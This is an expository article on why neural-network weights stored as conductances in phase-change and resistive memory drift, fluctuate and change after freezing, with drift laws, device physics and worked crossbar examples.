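# Why analog and memristive synapses resist being frozen: conductance drift and unintended weight change

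## What it means to freeze a network whose weights are conductances

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters. Most of these are weights, numbers that set how strongly one unit of the network influences another. Training changes the weights, and engineers usually freeze them afterwards, which means they stop all intended updates. They then run the network on new inputs, a stage called inference.

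Most networks run on digital chips, which store each weight as a string of bits. Some analog chips instead store each weight as the electrical conductance of a microscopic device. Conductance is the current through a device divided by the voltage across it, and in these devices it is measured in microsiemens (µS), or millionths of an ampere per volt. Analog chips can save energy because they multiply where the weights are stored, whereas a digital processor spends much of its power moving weights from memory to the arithmetic unit. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2024), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, cite a projection that analog chips would be 40 to 140 times as energy-efficient as Nvidia's A100 graphics processor.

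Freezing a digital network is simple. Once software or circuitry blocks writes to the weight memory, every bit of every weight stays the same. The physical state of a memory cell can still change slightly, but the read circuit only distinguishes 0 from 1, so a small change does not affect the value it reads. Anyone can check that the weights are unchanged with a hash function, which condenses a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the string. If an inspector computes the hash on the day of approval and gets the same string a year later, that is, for practical purposes, proof that no weight has changed.

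Freezing a network on an analog chip only stops the write pulses. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* describes one such chip, NeuRRAM, which has separate modes for programming weights and for multiplication. In the weight-programming mode, its circuits apply write and read voltages to one selected cell at a time. Freezing a network on NeuRRAM means keeping the chip out of this mode. The multiplication mode still applies a read voltage across the cells, and neither mode keeps the atoms inside them from moving.

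Hashing does not work for analog weights either. To hash a weight, the inspector must first measure it, and two measurements of the same device seldom agree to the last digit. If one reading among hundreds of thousands lands on the neighbouring digital step, the whole hash changes, even if no device has changed. The inspector also cannot keep a perfect copy for comparison. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) reports that devices differ so much from chip to chip that engineers cannot simply copy trained weights from one to another. Researchers call this "mortal computation" because the learned solution does not outlive its hardware. Even on the original chip, according to the same survey, weights may drift in operation and make periodic retraining or recalibration necessary.

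### How a crossbar multiplies

The main arithmetic of a neural network is the multiplication of a list of inputs by a table of weights. An analog chip does this in a crossbar, a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a device at every crossing. As *Design Space Exploration of In-Memory Computing Implementations for Discrete Fourier Transform* (2026) sets out, a converter at the edge of the grid turns each digital input into a voltage on one row. By Ohm's law, a device of conductance G under a voltage V passes a current G × V, and that is the product. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents that flow into one column wire add up, and that is the sum. The current at the foot of column j is therefore

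I_j = G_1j V_1 + G_2j V_2 + …

and a second converter turns it back into a digital number. All the columns deliver their sums at once, in a single electrical step.

Because conductances cannot be negative, a weight is usually stored in two devices, called a differential pair. The circuit subtracts one device's current from the other's, so the weight corresponds to G+ minus G−. In *Accurate deep neural network inference using computational phase-change memory*, Joshi, Le Gallo and colleagues (2020) map the largest weight in each layer to 25 µS and scale the others in proportion. For a positive weight, they program the plus device and set the minus device's conductance close to zero. For a negative weight, they do the reverse.

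A network of two inputs and two outputs is enough to see the arithmetic. Let the first input be 0.2 V and the second 0.1 V, and let the pairs hold these conductances in µS:

| | Output A (G+, G−) | Output B (G+, G−) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1: 0.2 V | 20, 0 | 0, 5 |
| Input 2: 0.1 V | 0, 10 | 15, 0 |

The four weights are +20 and −10 for output A, and −5 and +15 for output B. Microsiemens times volts gives microamperes (µA). The plus column of A carries 0.2 × 20 = 4 µA and its minus column carries 0.1 × 10 = 1 µA, so output A is 3 µA. Output B is 0.1 × 15 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.5 µA.

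Suppose that nobody writes to the array, but the 5 µS device drifts up to 8 µS. Output B becomes 1.5 − 1.6 = −0.1 µA. Because the sign has flipped, a network that passes only positive sums to its next layer, as many do, would pass nothing. If the 10 µS device instead falls to 8 µS, the weight it stores rises from −10 to −8, and output A rises from 3.0 to 3.2 µA. With paired devices, a weight can therefore increase (potentiation) because a device lost conductance, or decrease (depression) because one gained it.

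### Phase-change and resistive memory

Most experiments on this problem use one of two kinds of device. A phase-change memory (PCM) device holds a small volume of an alloy, commonly of germanium, antimony and tellurium, between two electrodes. The alloy conducts well when it is crystalline and badly when it is glassy (amorphous). According to *Memristive Physical Reservoir Computing*, the resistivities of the two states often differ by more than a factor of a thousand. The bottom electrode is much narrower than the top one, so the current concentrates near it and heats the alloy just above. In the cells that Joshi and colleagues used, the bottom electrode has a radius of about 20 nanometres.

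A short, strong pulse (RESET) melts the alloy there, and the melt cools so fast that it solidifies as glass. On the IBM test chip, 450 µA for 50 nanoseconds was enough. The glass forms a dome over the electrode, which blocks the current and lowers the conductance. A longer, weaker pulse (SET) warms the glass without melting it, and part of the dome crystallizes again. The size of the dome sets the conductance and can vary almost continuously. To read the device, the chip applies 0.3 V and measures the current. A device at 25 µS then passes 7.5 µA, while the pulses that tune it are 80 µA or more.

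Resistive memory (RRAM) instead stores its value in a conducting filament. *Resistive Switching Random-Access Memory (RRAM)* (Ielmini and Pedretti, 2025) describes the typical device as a thin insulating layer, often hafnium oxide, between two metal electrodes. An initial high voltage causes a controlled breakdown of the insulator, which leaves the filament across it. In the common oxide devices, the filament is rich in oxygen vacancies, sites missing an oxygen atom. A voltage of one polarity (reset) moves these vacancies, which opens a gap in the filament and lowers the conductance. A longer or higher reset voltage widens the gap. The opposite polarity (set) refills the gap, and the current limit during this step determines how conductive the filament becomes.

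Reading an RRAM device means applying a voltage to the same two electrodes used to write it, but a smaller one. Ielmini and Pedretti therefore divide its operation into a "static" regime at low voltage, where the device holds a pretrained weight, and a "dynamic" regime at high voltage, where pulses change it. Operators freeze a network by keeping its devices in the static regime, and this works to the extent that the conductances don't change there.

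A single pulse does not reliably bring either kind of device to a chosen conductance. Programmers therefore use write-and-verify, a loop that reads the device, compares the result with the target and applies a corrective pulse. Joshi and colleagues averaged five readings per round, accepted a PCM device once it came within 0.25 µS of its target, and allowed at most 55 rounds. Of the devices with a nonzero target, 99.1 per cent converged. NeuRRAM's set pulses start at 1.2 V and its reset pulses at 1.5 V, and both grow in steps of 0.1 V until the cell is within 1 µS of its target, which takes 8.52 pulses on average. *Hardware-Adaptive and Superlinear-Capacity Memristor-based Associative Memory* (2025) uses a looser tolerance of 5 µS on devices that range from 0 to 150 µS.

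These tolerances are 1 to about 3 per cent of the range in use, and tightening them takes many programming cycles. On the devices in *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026), getting the error below 1 µS takes about 50 cycles per cell. The precision also does not last. When Joshi and colleagues measured their PCM devices about 25 seconds after programming, the conductances scattered around their targets with a standard deviation of up to 1.2 µS, several times the tolerance of the loop, probably because of read noise and early drift.

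Four kinds of error are easy to run together at this point:

- Write error is the difference between the conductance that the programmer aimed at and the one that the device has when the loop ends.
- Read noise is the fluctuation of the measured conductance from one reading to another, partly within microseconds and partly much more slowly.
- Drift is a change of the conductance with time alone, which in PCM is a fall that follows a power law.
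- Read disturb is a lasting change that the read voltage itself causes.

A network can be trained to tolerate its hardware without separating the sources of weight error. Joshi and colleagues combine them, along with several circuit faults, into a single error term that may reach 1 to 10 per cent of the weight in existing devices. The distinction matters for freezing, because freezing prevents new write errors but does not correct existing ones or prevent read noise, drift or read disturb.

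### Three things that "frozen" can mean

Freezing a network on a digital chip preserves everything about it, but on an analog chip "frozen" could mean three different things. A regulator who approves a "locked" model would have to say which one the approval covers. "Same weights" means that every stored value is the same as when the network was frozen. "Same outputs" means that the network still gives the same answer to every possible input. "Same performance" means that its average accuracy on a fixed test has not changed.

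In an ideal machine, if the weights and the rest of the circuit stay the same, every input produces the same output as before. Any average over those outputs, including accuracy, therefore stays the same too.

The ladder does not work in the other direction, because a network can produce the same outputs after its weights have changed. If all the conductances in the small crossbar above fall by 10 per cent, output A drops from 3 to 2.7 µA and output B from 0.5 to 0.45 µA. A digital circuit behind the array can divide both by 0.9 to bring them back to 3 and 0.5. The same correction restores the original outputs for any other input, even though every nonzero weight in the array has changed.

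Without the correction, if the network's answer is whichever output is larger, A is still larger than B for every input where it was before, so accuracy stays the same although both outputs have changed. Accuracy can also stay the same when the answers themselves change. A network that is right on 93 of 100 test images before and after a year in service may have failed on a different seven each time.

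Even the first rung is weaker on analog hardware than it looks. The simulator that Le Gallo and colleagues describe models a crossbar multiplication, with the converters and the input noise left out, as

y_i = Σ_j (w_ij + σ_w ξ_ij) x_j + σ_out ξ_i

where x_j are the inputs, w_ij the stored weights and y_i the outputs. Each ξ is a random number that the simulator draws afresh for every multiplication, and the two σ set the size of the noise in the weights and at the output. On a scale where the largest weight and the largest input are both 1, typical settings are 0.01 for σ_w and 0.04 for σ_out. The stored weights do not move from one multiplication to the next, and the outputs differ all the same. If two classes are nearly tied for some image, the noise alone can decide between them.

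So on such a chip, "same weights implies same outputs" holds only statistically, meaning that unchanged weights in an unchanged circuit give an unchanged distribution of outputs. Any stricter guarantee needs a stated tolerance and starting time. The starting time matters because the devices change fastest just after programming. Joshi and colleagues took their first measurement about 25 seconds after programming, while the NeuRRAM experiments began at least 30 minutes after it, so their baselines are quite different.

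Researchers differ on how much of this an analog chip can offer, and most of them take one of four views.

- No weight is fixed. Rivera-Sierra, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Is in the Reading*, argue that in a memristor (a resistor with memory, such as an RRAM cell) the voltage that reads the state also drives it, which makes every read a weak write.
- The change can be corrected outside the array. Joshi and colleagues let the PCM devices drift and adjust the digital processing behind them, in the simplest case with one scaling factor for a whole crossbar.
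- Devices can be made stable enough. *Forward-only learning in memristor arrays with month-scale stability* (2026) puts this to the test with a trained array that receives no further programming pulses, undergoes a reading every 2 seconds for 25 hours, and has its accuracy tracked throughout.
- Weights must be checked and rewritten. *A compute-in-memory chip based on resistive random-access memory* already does this while loading a network, in three passes that measure every cell and reprogram those that have strayed, and to do the same in service would mean switching back on the write pulses that freezing had switched off.

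## How phase-change synapses drift with no write and no read

A phase-change device begins to change as soon as its programming pulse ends and the molten dome cools. The atoms of a liquid constantly rearrange, settling into a structure that depends on the temperature, and each rearrangement takes longer as the liquid gets colder. *A free energy landscape analysis of resistance fluctuations in a memristive device* (Walfort, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes how, at some temperature, the atoms rearrange too slowly to keep up with the cooling, and the material falls out of equilibrium and becomes a glass.

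The glass therefore starts with roughly the structure of a much hotter liquid. Its atoms still move a little, and over time they shift towards the structure the liquid would have at room temperature if it could cool that far without crystallizing. Physicists call this structural relaxation, and *Effect of Peierls-like distortions on transport in amorphous phase change devices* points out that all glasses go through it. Ambient heat drives the process and no voltage is needed, so it continues when the chip's power is off.

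The glass conducts less as it ages. In the germanium telluride (GeTe) cells of Walfort and colleagues, the resistance rose from 30 kΩ to 3 MΩ within a second of the melt and kept rising for weeks. Chip users mostly encounter the slow rise after that first second.

### The drift law and its numbers

The slow part follows a power law:

G(t) = G(t0)(t/t0)^−ν

Here t is the time since the programming pulse, t0 is the time of a reference measurement, and ν is the drift exponent. Device physicists often write the same law for resistance, which rises as (t/t0)^ν.

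Petropoulos, Boybat and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Emulation of Memristive Crossbar Arrays for In-Memory Computing*, use a mean ν of 0.06 for IBM devices programmed to about 5 µS. With this exponent, and with t0 = 25 s as in the experiment of Joshi and colleagues, the law gives:

| Time since programming | t/t0 | Conductance left |
|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 1 | 100% |
| 1,000 seconds | 40 | 80% |
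| 1 day | 3,456 | 61% |
| 1 year | about 1.26 million | 43% |

Every tenfold increase in time multiplies the conductance by 10^−0.06, or 0.87. The device therefore loses 13 per cent of its conductance between 25 and 250 seconds, and 13 per cent of what is left between the first year and the tenth. The fractional rate of loss at time t is ν/t, which is 0.24 per cent per second at the first measurement, 0.25 per cent per hour after a day and 0.5 per cent per month after a year.

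An operator can use this slowdown by waiting before recording the baseline, but even with a baseline taken one day after programming, the device's conductance falls to 70 per cent of that value by the end of the year.

The law cannot hold down to t = 0, where it would give an infinite conductance. Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi (2026), in *On the origin of in-gap states in amorphous Ge2Sb2Te5*, note that experimenters have seen GeTe depart from it at both short and long times. The figure for one year is an extrapolation; the two large array experiments described below lasted 27 hours and a little under five days.

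### What changes inside the glass

The glass is a semiconductor, so its charge carriers need a certain energy, E_A, to move freely, and they get it from heat. The conductance is therefore proportional to exp(−E_A/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At room temperature kT is about 26 thousandths of an electronvolt (meV). Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi write that Boniardi, Pirovano, Ielmini and colleagues showed in 2009 that E_A grows with the logarithm of time in the usual alloy, Ge2Sb2Te5 (GST).

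The power law follows from this. If E_A increases by a × ln(t/t0), the conductance falls by the factor exp(−a ln(t/t0)/kT), which is (t/t0)^(−a/kT), so the drift exponent ν is a/kT. For ν = 0.06 at room temperature, a is about 1.5 meV, and the barrier rises by about 13 meV in the first day. This rise is only half of kT, but it lowers the conductance by 39 per cent.

It is harder to explain why the barrier rises. Ielmini and colleagues proposed in 2009 that it rises because defects are gradually repaired. A perfect semiconductor has a band gap, a range of energies that no electron in it can have. Badly bonded atoms create extra states inside this gap, which carriers can use as intermediate steps to reach energies where they move freely. When the atoms relax into better positions, some of these states disappear and the gap widens, so carriers need more energy to get through.

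This model also explains the logarithmic dependence on time. Each defect must cross an energy barrier to relax, and the time this takes grows exponentially with the barrier's height. Defects with the lowest barriers therefore relax first, and each tenfold increase in time extends relaxation to barriers higher by the same fixed amount. If barrier heights are evenly distributed, the same number of defects relax in each tenfold increase in time.

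Le Gallo and colleagues proposed a different version in 2018, in which the whole network of bonds relaxes together. *Modeling Electrical Resistance Drift with Ultrafast Saturation of OTS Selectors* (2021) sets out its equations. An order parameter Σ describes the state of the network, and relaxation proceeds at the rate

r(t) = v0 exp(−E_b(t)/kT)

where v0 is the frequency at which the network attempts to relax. The barrier E_b rises as the glass relaxes, so each step makes the next one slower. If the barrier rises in proportion to the relaxation already achieved, the progress again follows the logarithm of time. The local and the collective version thus predict nearly the same curve, and for that reason drift measurements alone have not decided between them. Walfort and colleagues still describe both as live interpretations.

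Computer simulations can show which atoms are involved in the drift. Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi generated 40 small models of amorphous GST, each of 216 or 297 atoms, and calculated where the states in the gap sit. Of the 40 deep states they examined closely, about three quarters involved a "wrong bond", one that the crystal does not contain, such as a bond between two germanium atoms. They then forced one model to age by pushing the atoms near two of these states over the nearest energy barriers. Four states disappeared from the gap, the model's energy fell by 0.6 eV, and the gap widened by 50 meV. Optical measurements on real films had shown a widening of 42 meV after 172 hours at room temperature.

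The agreement is encouraging, but it comes from a single model, and the simulation forced relaxation only in the regions that held the unwanted states. It shows that relaxation there would raise the resistance, but not that a real glass relaxes there first. One X-ray study of GeTe also pointed to an increase in germanium–germanium bonds with age, whereas these bonds disappear in the simulations. Abou El Kheir and Bernasconi leave this discrepancy unresolved.

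### Rival explanations

An older explanation is mechanical. The crystal around the glass is denser than the glass and squeezes it, and in 2007 Karpov and colleagues attributed drift to the slow release of this stress. Mitra and Jung (2010) supported this idea in *Extremely Low Drift in Amorphous Phase Change Nanowire Materials*. Their thin wires, which can shed stress more easily than an alloy enclosed in a cell, hardly drifted. But Rizzi and colleagues later measured the same drift exponent in stress-free films as in as-deposited ones, which is hard to explain if stress is the main cause.

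In a more serious rival explanation, the resistance can rise without the atoms moving or the structure ageing. Konstantinou, Mocanu and colleagues describe it in *Revealing the intrinsic nature of the mid-gap defects in amorphous Ge2Sb2Te5*. In a memory cell, a dense electric current melts the alloy, so the glass forms while full of moving charge, and many of its traps fill. The trapped carriers later escape through thermal motion, and the current that a read voltage produces changes as they do.

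Experiments with light and with strong electric fields favour the electronic account. Light reduces drift even at very low temperatures, where atoms should hardly move. *Accelerating and Stopping Resistance Drift in Phase Change Memory Cells* (2020) reports that strong fields accelerated drift in cells between 125 and 300 kelvin and then stopped it almost completely, at currents too small to heat the device much. Defenders of structural relaxation can answer part of this, because a field may also lower the barriers that atoms have to cross. Konstantinou and colleagues also used the electronic account to explain the very fast rise in resistance just after the pulse, so it could be right about that rise without explaining the drift over the following weeks.

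In *Drift of Schottky Barrier Height in Phase Change Materials*, Nir-Harwood, Cohen and colleagues (2024) found that most of the resistance in cells about 50 nanometres thick comes from the contacts between alloy and metal, where carriers must cross an energy barrier of roughly 200 meV. This barrier rose with the logarithm of time, by 1 to 30 meV over the experiments, depending on temperature. The finding shows where drift has its electrical effect but not what causes it. Nir-Harwood and colleagues say that it fits structural relaxation but does not exclude a purely electronic cause.

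Most of the evidence now favours structural relaxation as the main process, although the atomic details remain disputed. Calorimetry has shown that amorphous phase-change material releases heat while its resistance drifts, as a relaxing glass should. In *Amorphous phase-change memory alloy with no resistance drift*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the structural account to choose an alloy, CrTe3, whose glass lacks the structural ingredients thought to relax. Its films showed practically no drift between −200 and 165 °C. This result strongly supports the structural account, though CrTe3 may also have different traps from the alloys that drift.

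The widening of the band gap cannot fully explain the drift either. Rütten, Kaes and colleagues (2015), in *Relation between bandgap and resistance drift in amorphous phase change materials*, saw the gap widen in three materials as they aged, but in one of them the energy needed for conduction rose much less than the gap. Walfort and colleagues doubt that electronic effects can be separated from atomic ones, since a carrier that enters or leaves a trap disturbs the bonds around it. On any of these accounts, blocking write pulses does not remove the cause of the drift.

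### Why devices drift at different rates

If every device had the same ν, one factor per crossbar, as Joshi and colleagues use, would undo the drift.

However, the exponent depends on the stored value. For doped GST devices made in a 90-nanometre process, Petropoulos and colleagues cite exponents from 0.03 to 0.1, depending on how much glass the programming pulse created. Boybat, Nandakumar and colleagues likewise found that the exponent varies with conductance in the mean behaviour of 10,000 devices (*Impact of conductance drift on multi-PCM synaptic architectures*, 2019).

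In ordinary devices, low conductances tend to drift faster than high ones, and a simple circuit model shows one reason. Suppose the read current passes through a glassy part and a crystalline part in series, and only the glass drifts. The device's drift exponent is then the glass's exponent multiplied by the glass's share of the total resistance. A device with a large glassy dome gets nearly all its resistance from glass, so it drifts at nearly the glass's rate. If the dome is small enough to contribute only half the resistance, the device drifts at half the glass's rate.

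Devices programmed to the same conductance also drift at different rates, because the atoms freeze into a different arrangement after each melt. Petropoulos and colleagues model this variation by giving the drift exponent ν a standard deviation of 0.02. If three devices with exponents of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 all start at 10 µS, they have 7.2, 6.1 and 5.2 µS left after a day, and 5.7, 4.3 and 3.2 µS after a year. The relative spread between devices is approximately the standard deviation of ν times ln(t/t0), which gives 16 per cent after a day and 28 per cent after a year. Drift therefore slowly undoes the precision that write-and-verify achieved, even if a circuit corrects the average perfectly.

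Engineers noticed this scatter long before they built neural networks from these devices. *Phase change memory technology* (2010) describes short-term drift as a random process that varies from cell to cell and broadens the distribution of each stored level. It compares four levels just after programming and after 400 hours at room temperature. More recent measurements suggest that a single exponent does not describe every state well. *Cryogenic In-Memory Computing with Phase-Change Memory* (2025) found the steady rise in resistance mainly in devices close to the fully glassy state. In intermediate states, which an analog network needs for most of its weights, the drift fluctuated randomly.

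### Fluctuations on top of the drift

Even without drift, the conductance would not stand still, because the glass also produces a strong fluctuation known as 1/f noise. The name refers to its spectrum: the power of the noise at frequency f is proportional to 1/f, so slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. Petropoulos and colleagues write it as

S(f) = I² Q / f

where I is the mean read current and Q measures how noisy the device is. They programmed 100 devices to each of several conductances between 2 and 40 µS and read them for about nine seconds. Q ranged from 5.1 × 10^−5 to 1.1 × 10^−3 and was larger at lower conductances.

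The noise over any tenfold range of frequencies has a relative variance of Q × ln 10, so its standard deviation is about 1 per cent of the current in the quietest states and 5 per cent in the noisiest. A longer observation includes slower fluctuations, so the total noise grows gradually. When someone checks a frozen weight, averaging a thousand quick readings removes the fast fluctuations, but a fluctuation that lasts an hour remains in the average and looks like a change in the weight.

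In some phase-change devices, conductance jumps in large steps instead of wavering, a behavior known as random telegraph noise. *Rapid yet accurate Tile-circuit and device modeling for Analog In-Memory Computing* (2025) reports such jumps in a group of devices from an array of 16,384, read days after programming so that drift would hardly affect the result.

Walfort and colleagues observed such steps individually. They used heating pulses to crystallize part of the glass in a GeTe cell until only a small volume of glass remained. The smooth 1/f noise then gave way to jumps between a few distinct resistances, which models with four to six states described well. The largest jumps changed the resistance by about 10 per cent. The states recurred, so these jumps are reversible, unlike drift, but the same atomic movements probably underlie both. As devices shrink and their glass contains fewer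 atoms, a single rearrangement will account for more of the stored weight.

### Crystallization, the change in the other direction

Relaxation lowers the energy of the glass, but the crystal has a lower energy still, so the dome will crystallize given enough time. Crystallization raises the conductance, as it does during a SET pulse, but at rest the only heat driving it comes from the surroundings.

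Crystallization is extremely slow at room temperature. *Evolution of Short‐Range Order of Amorphous GeTe Upon Structural Relaxation* puts the lifetime of the amorphous phase at several decades or more. That lifetime is the relevant measure for a digital memory, which only has to distinguish the amorphous phase from the crystalline one. An analog weight is more sensitive, because its value changes when even a thin shell around the amorphous dome crystallizes. Heat shortens the lifetime, so in a warm chip some devices may lose conductance through relaxation while others begin to gain it through crystal growth. Near room temperature, drift is by far the larger effect over the first years.

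### How a falling conductance can strengthen a weight

Unequal drift in a differential pair is enough to increase a weight, even without crystallization. For example, a pair might have G+ = 10 µS and G− = 9 µS 25 seconds after programming, giving a weight of +1 µS. The plus device could have a drift exponent of 0.08 and the minus device one of 0.03, both within the range that Petropoulos and colleagues cite.

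| Time since programming | G+ (µS) | G− (µS) | Weight (µS) | Weight with the exponents exchanged (µS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 seconds | 10.0 | 9.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| 206 seconds | 8.4 | 8.4 | 0.0 | +1.8 |
| 1 day | 5.2 | 7.0 | −1.8 | +3.1 |

The weight reaches zero in less than four minutes, and after a day it is negative and almost twice its original size. An input that used to excite the next unit now inhibits it, although both devices have only lost conductance.

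The last column shows the same pair with the exponents exchanged. The minus device's conductance now falls faster, to 4.7 µS after a day, while the plus device still has 7.8 µS. The weight has tripled, although no write pulse was applied and neither device became more conductive. If the plus device did not drift, the fall of G− alone would raise the weight to +5.3 µS. In a comparison of the weights before and after, this potentiation would look like the result of training.

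How often this happens depends on how the programmer uses the pair. Joshi and colleagues set one of the two devices close to zero conductance, which leaves almost nothing to subtract, so drift can shrink a weight but hardly reverse its sign.

A network that learns on the chip is more exposed to drift. SET pulses can raise a phase-change device's conductance in small steps, but a RESET pulse lowers it abruptly, so training often strengthens a weight by raising G+ and weakens it by raising G−. After many updates, both devices may have substantial conductances that differ only slightly, as in the example.

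### Drift in whole networks

In *Supervised Learning in Spiking Neural Networks with Phase-Change Memory Synapses*, Nandakumar, Boybat and colleagues (2019) trained a spiking neural network, in which units exchange brief pulses and the timing of the pulses carries information. Each unit accumulates incoming current and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The network had 132 inputs and 168 outputs, joined by 22,176 synapses. Each synapse used eight phase-change devices, four on the plus side and four on the minus side, for a total of 177,408 devices.

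The network's task was to turn a recording of a person saying the letters I, B and M into images of the letters, with one output unit per pixel. The chip held the weights, and software simulated the units. Nandakumar and colleagues measured the share of the 987 desired spikes that the network produced within 25 milliseconds of the right moment. After training, the best score was 85.7 per cent, compared with 98.9 per cent for the same network with 64-bit digital weights.

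The experimenters then stopped training and only read the devices, at longer and longer intervals. Over 4 × 10^5 seconds (about four and a half days), the accuracy dropped by 70 per cent. Falling conductances had reduced the current into the output units, which fired late or not at all. The task made the network unusually sensitive to this loss, because an output unit had to reach a fixed threshold to spike. A classifier can tolerate a loss that all its outputs share.

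Nandakumar and colleagues reduced the drop to 13.6 per cent by multiplying every conductance by t^0.035, where t is the number of seconds since training. This factor was about 1.57 at the end of the experiment. They attribute the remaining loss to differences in ν between devices and between conductance levels, which a common factor cannot remove. During and just after training, devices in the same array have also been drifting for different lengths of time, because each programming pulse restarts the drift of the device it reaches.

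In a more ordinary network, the average course of drift is quite predictable. Petropoulos and colleagues stored a handwritten-digit classifier in about 400,000 devices and followed it for more than 27 hours. They also ran an emulator, a digital circuit that gave each simulated device 1/f noise and a random exponent with mean 0.06 and standard deviation 0.02. The emulator reproduced both the accuracy over time and the changing distribution of the conductances. Because it drew the exponents at random, it can predict how many devices will lose a third of their conductance, but not which ones.

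Researchers have since improved the device design that the spiking network used. Syed, Coccia and colleagues (2026), in *Analogue Phase Change Computational Memory with High Precision Reads*, measured 64 devices in a crossbar. In each device, a thin conducting film carries the read current past the glass. In one variant the median drift exponent was 0.006, a tenth of the value used in the table above. From the same starting time of 25 seconds, such a device would keep 95 per cent of its conductance after a day and, if the law holds that long, 92 per cent after a year. The exponent still depends on the stored value, but in the opposite direction from ordinary devices. The larger the glassy region, the more of the current flows through the film, so the states with the most glass drift least and those in the middle of the range drift more.

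## How resistive-memory synapses change at rest and when they are read

The conductance of a resistive-memory device also changes, although the device contains no ageing glass. The conductance depends on where oxygen vacancies sit in an oxide layer a few nanometres thick. Heat moves some of these vacancies while the chip is idle, and the voltage used to read the device can push them in one direction.

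### Why a new filament relaxes

A programming pulse rearranges vacancies very quickly, and some land in places they can easily leave. After the pulse, heat keeps them hopping at random. Some move out of the filament and others into the gap, so the conductance changes even with no voltage applied. Falcone, Clerico and colleagues (2025), in *All-in-One Analog AI Accelerator*, attribute the loss of stored values to this Brownian motion of defects. In analog RRAM, much of the change happens within a second of programming, and the rest follows more and more slowly.

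The thesis *Experimental Investigation of Programmed State Stability in OxRAM Resistive Memories* (2018) confirmed that the resistance of oxide cells changes with the logarithm of time. It also tested whether the sudden end of the programming pulse causes this instability, as sudden cooling does in phase-change memory. It does not seem to, because changing how fast the pulse fell had no effect. The choice of materials did affect the instability, and relaxation increased with temperature, although the thesis does not rule out other causes for that increase.

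The size of the change depends on the stored level. In *A Fully Digital Relaxation-Aware Analog Programming Technique for HfOx RRAM Arrays*, Erfanijazi, Camuñas-Mesa and colleagues (2023) programmed 64 hafnium-oxide cells to each of eight conductance levels between about 0 and 100 µS and measured them again after 1,000 seconds. Cells at the lowest level (below 30 µS) and the highest (above 71 µS) hardly changed, but those in between changed so much that only three of the eight levels remained distinguishable. The researchers then made the programming loop wait five seconds after each successful check, check again, and reprogram any cell that had left its target. With this wait, they could distinguish four levels after 1,000 seconds. The wait removed the fast part of the relaxation, but a slower, weaker part remained.

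He, Shim and colleagues (2021), in *Characterization and Mitigation of Relaxation Effects on Multi-level RRAM based In-Memory Computing*, found a similar pattern over days. They programmed arrays of 128 × 64 cells to four conductance levels, each cell within 5 per cent of its target, and followed them for up to 156 hours. Cells at the two intermediate levels lost the most conductance on average, and their values spread out the most. Much of the change came in the first 20 minutes, but conductance took about 80 hours to level off.

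They then put the measured conductances into a simulation of a network that classifies CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 87.35 to 11.58 per cent within 144 hours, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. The circuit contributed to this drop because it compared each column's output with reference voltages that were chosen just after programming and stayed fixed as the outputs shifted.

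He and colleagues attribute the instability of the intermediate levels to their weak filaments. At the lowest level, the gap is so wide that one stray vacancy barely increases the current. At the highest level, the filament is thick and the current has many paths, so adding or removing one vacancy has little effect. At the intermediate levels, the current has to pass through a few sites, so a single vacancy hop can change it noticeably.

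In the cells of Erfanijazi and colleagues, the lower intermediate levels mostly gained conductance, while the intermediate levels of He and colleagues lost it. One possible reason is how the cells were programmed. Erfanijazi and colleagues approached each target with reset pulses, which open a gap that returning vacancies could partly refill. Neither experiment tested this explanation, so the direction of relaxation needs to be measured in a new kind of device.

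### The drift model in IBM's toolkit

IBM's *Source code for aihwkit.inference.noise.reram* contains two models of RRAM for the simulator that Le Gallo and colleagues describe. IBM fitted one to published measurements from the NeuRRAM chip. In this model, the standard deviation of the conductance one day after programming is 0.7 µS for cells near zero, about 4 µS for cells near 14 µS and 2.7 µS for cells at 40 µS, the top of the range. The largest standard deviation is still about 4 µS after two days. The model's cells scatter around their targets, but their average conductance does not drift.

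The other model includes an average drift, and researchers have used it to simulate years of service:

G(t) = G(0) − 0.089 ln t + (0.042 ln t + 0.412) ξ

G(0) is the programmed conductance in µS, t is the time since programming in seconds, and ξ is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second term shifts all devices by the same amount, and the third shifts each device by a random amount.

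| Time since programming | Mean shift (µS) | Standard deviation (µS) | Devices above their starting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 0.00 | 0.41 | 50% |
| 1 hour | −0.73 | 0.76 | 17% |
| 1 day | −1.01 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 1 week | −1.18 | 0.97 | 11% |
| 1 year | −1.54 | 1.14 | 9% |
| 10 years | −1.74 | 1.23 | 8% |

On average, the devices lose conductance. *VeRA+* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) quotes the same model without the minus sign, so that the average device gains 1 µS in a day, and does not specify the base of the logarithm. The measurements behind the model show that the minus sign belongs there and that the logarithm is natural. Falcone and colleagues programmed 400 values between 10 and 90 µS and found an average change of about −0.7 µS after an hour. The formula gives −0.73 µS with the natural logarithm, which the code uses, and −0.32 µS with base 10.

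Even so, according to the formula, about one in eight devices has a higher conductance after a day than at the start, without being written or read. In a differential pair, both conductances fall by the same amount on average, so the mean shift largely cancels, but the random part does not. After a day, the standard deviation of the difference is √2 × 0.89, or about 1.3 µS, and roughly as many weights have increased as decreased. As with phase-change devices, one factor per crossbar cannot undo this scatter.

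IBM's *Inference with Analog CMO-ReRAM Statistical Model*, the documentation for this model, uses a single device per weight instead. The lowest conductance, 8 µS, represents a weight of −1, and the highest, 90 µS, represents +1. The mean shift does not cancel in this mapping, so a loss of 1 µS per device lowers every weight by 0.024, which weakens the positive weights and strengthens the negative ones.

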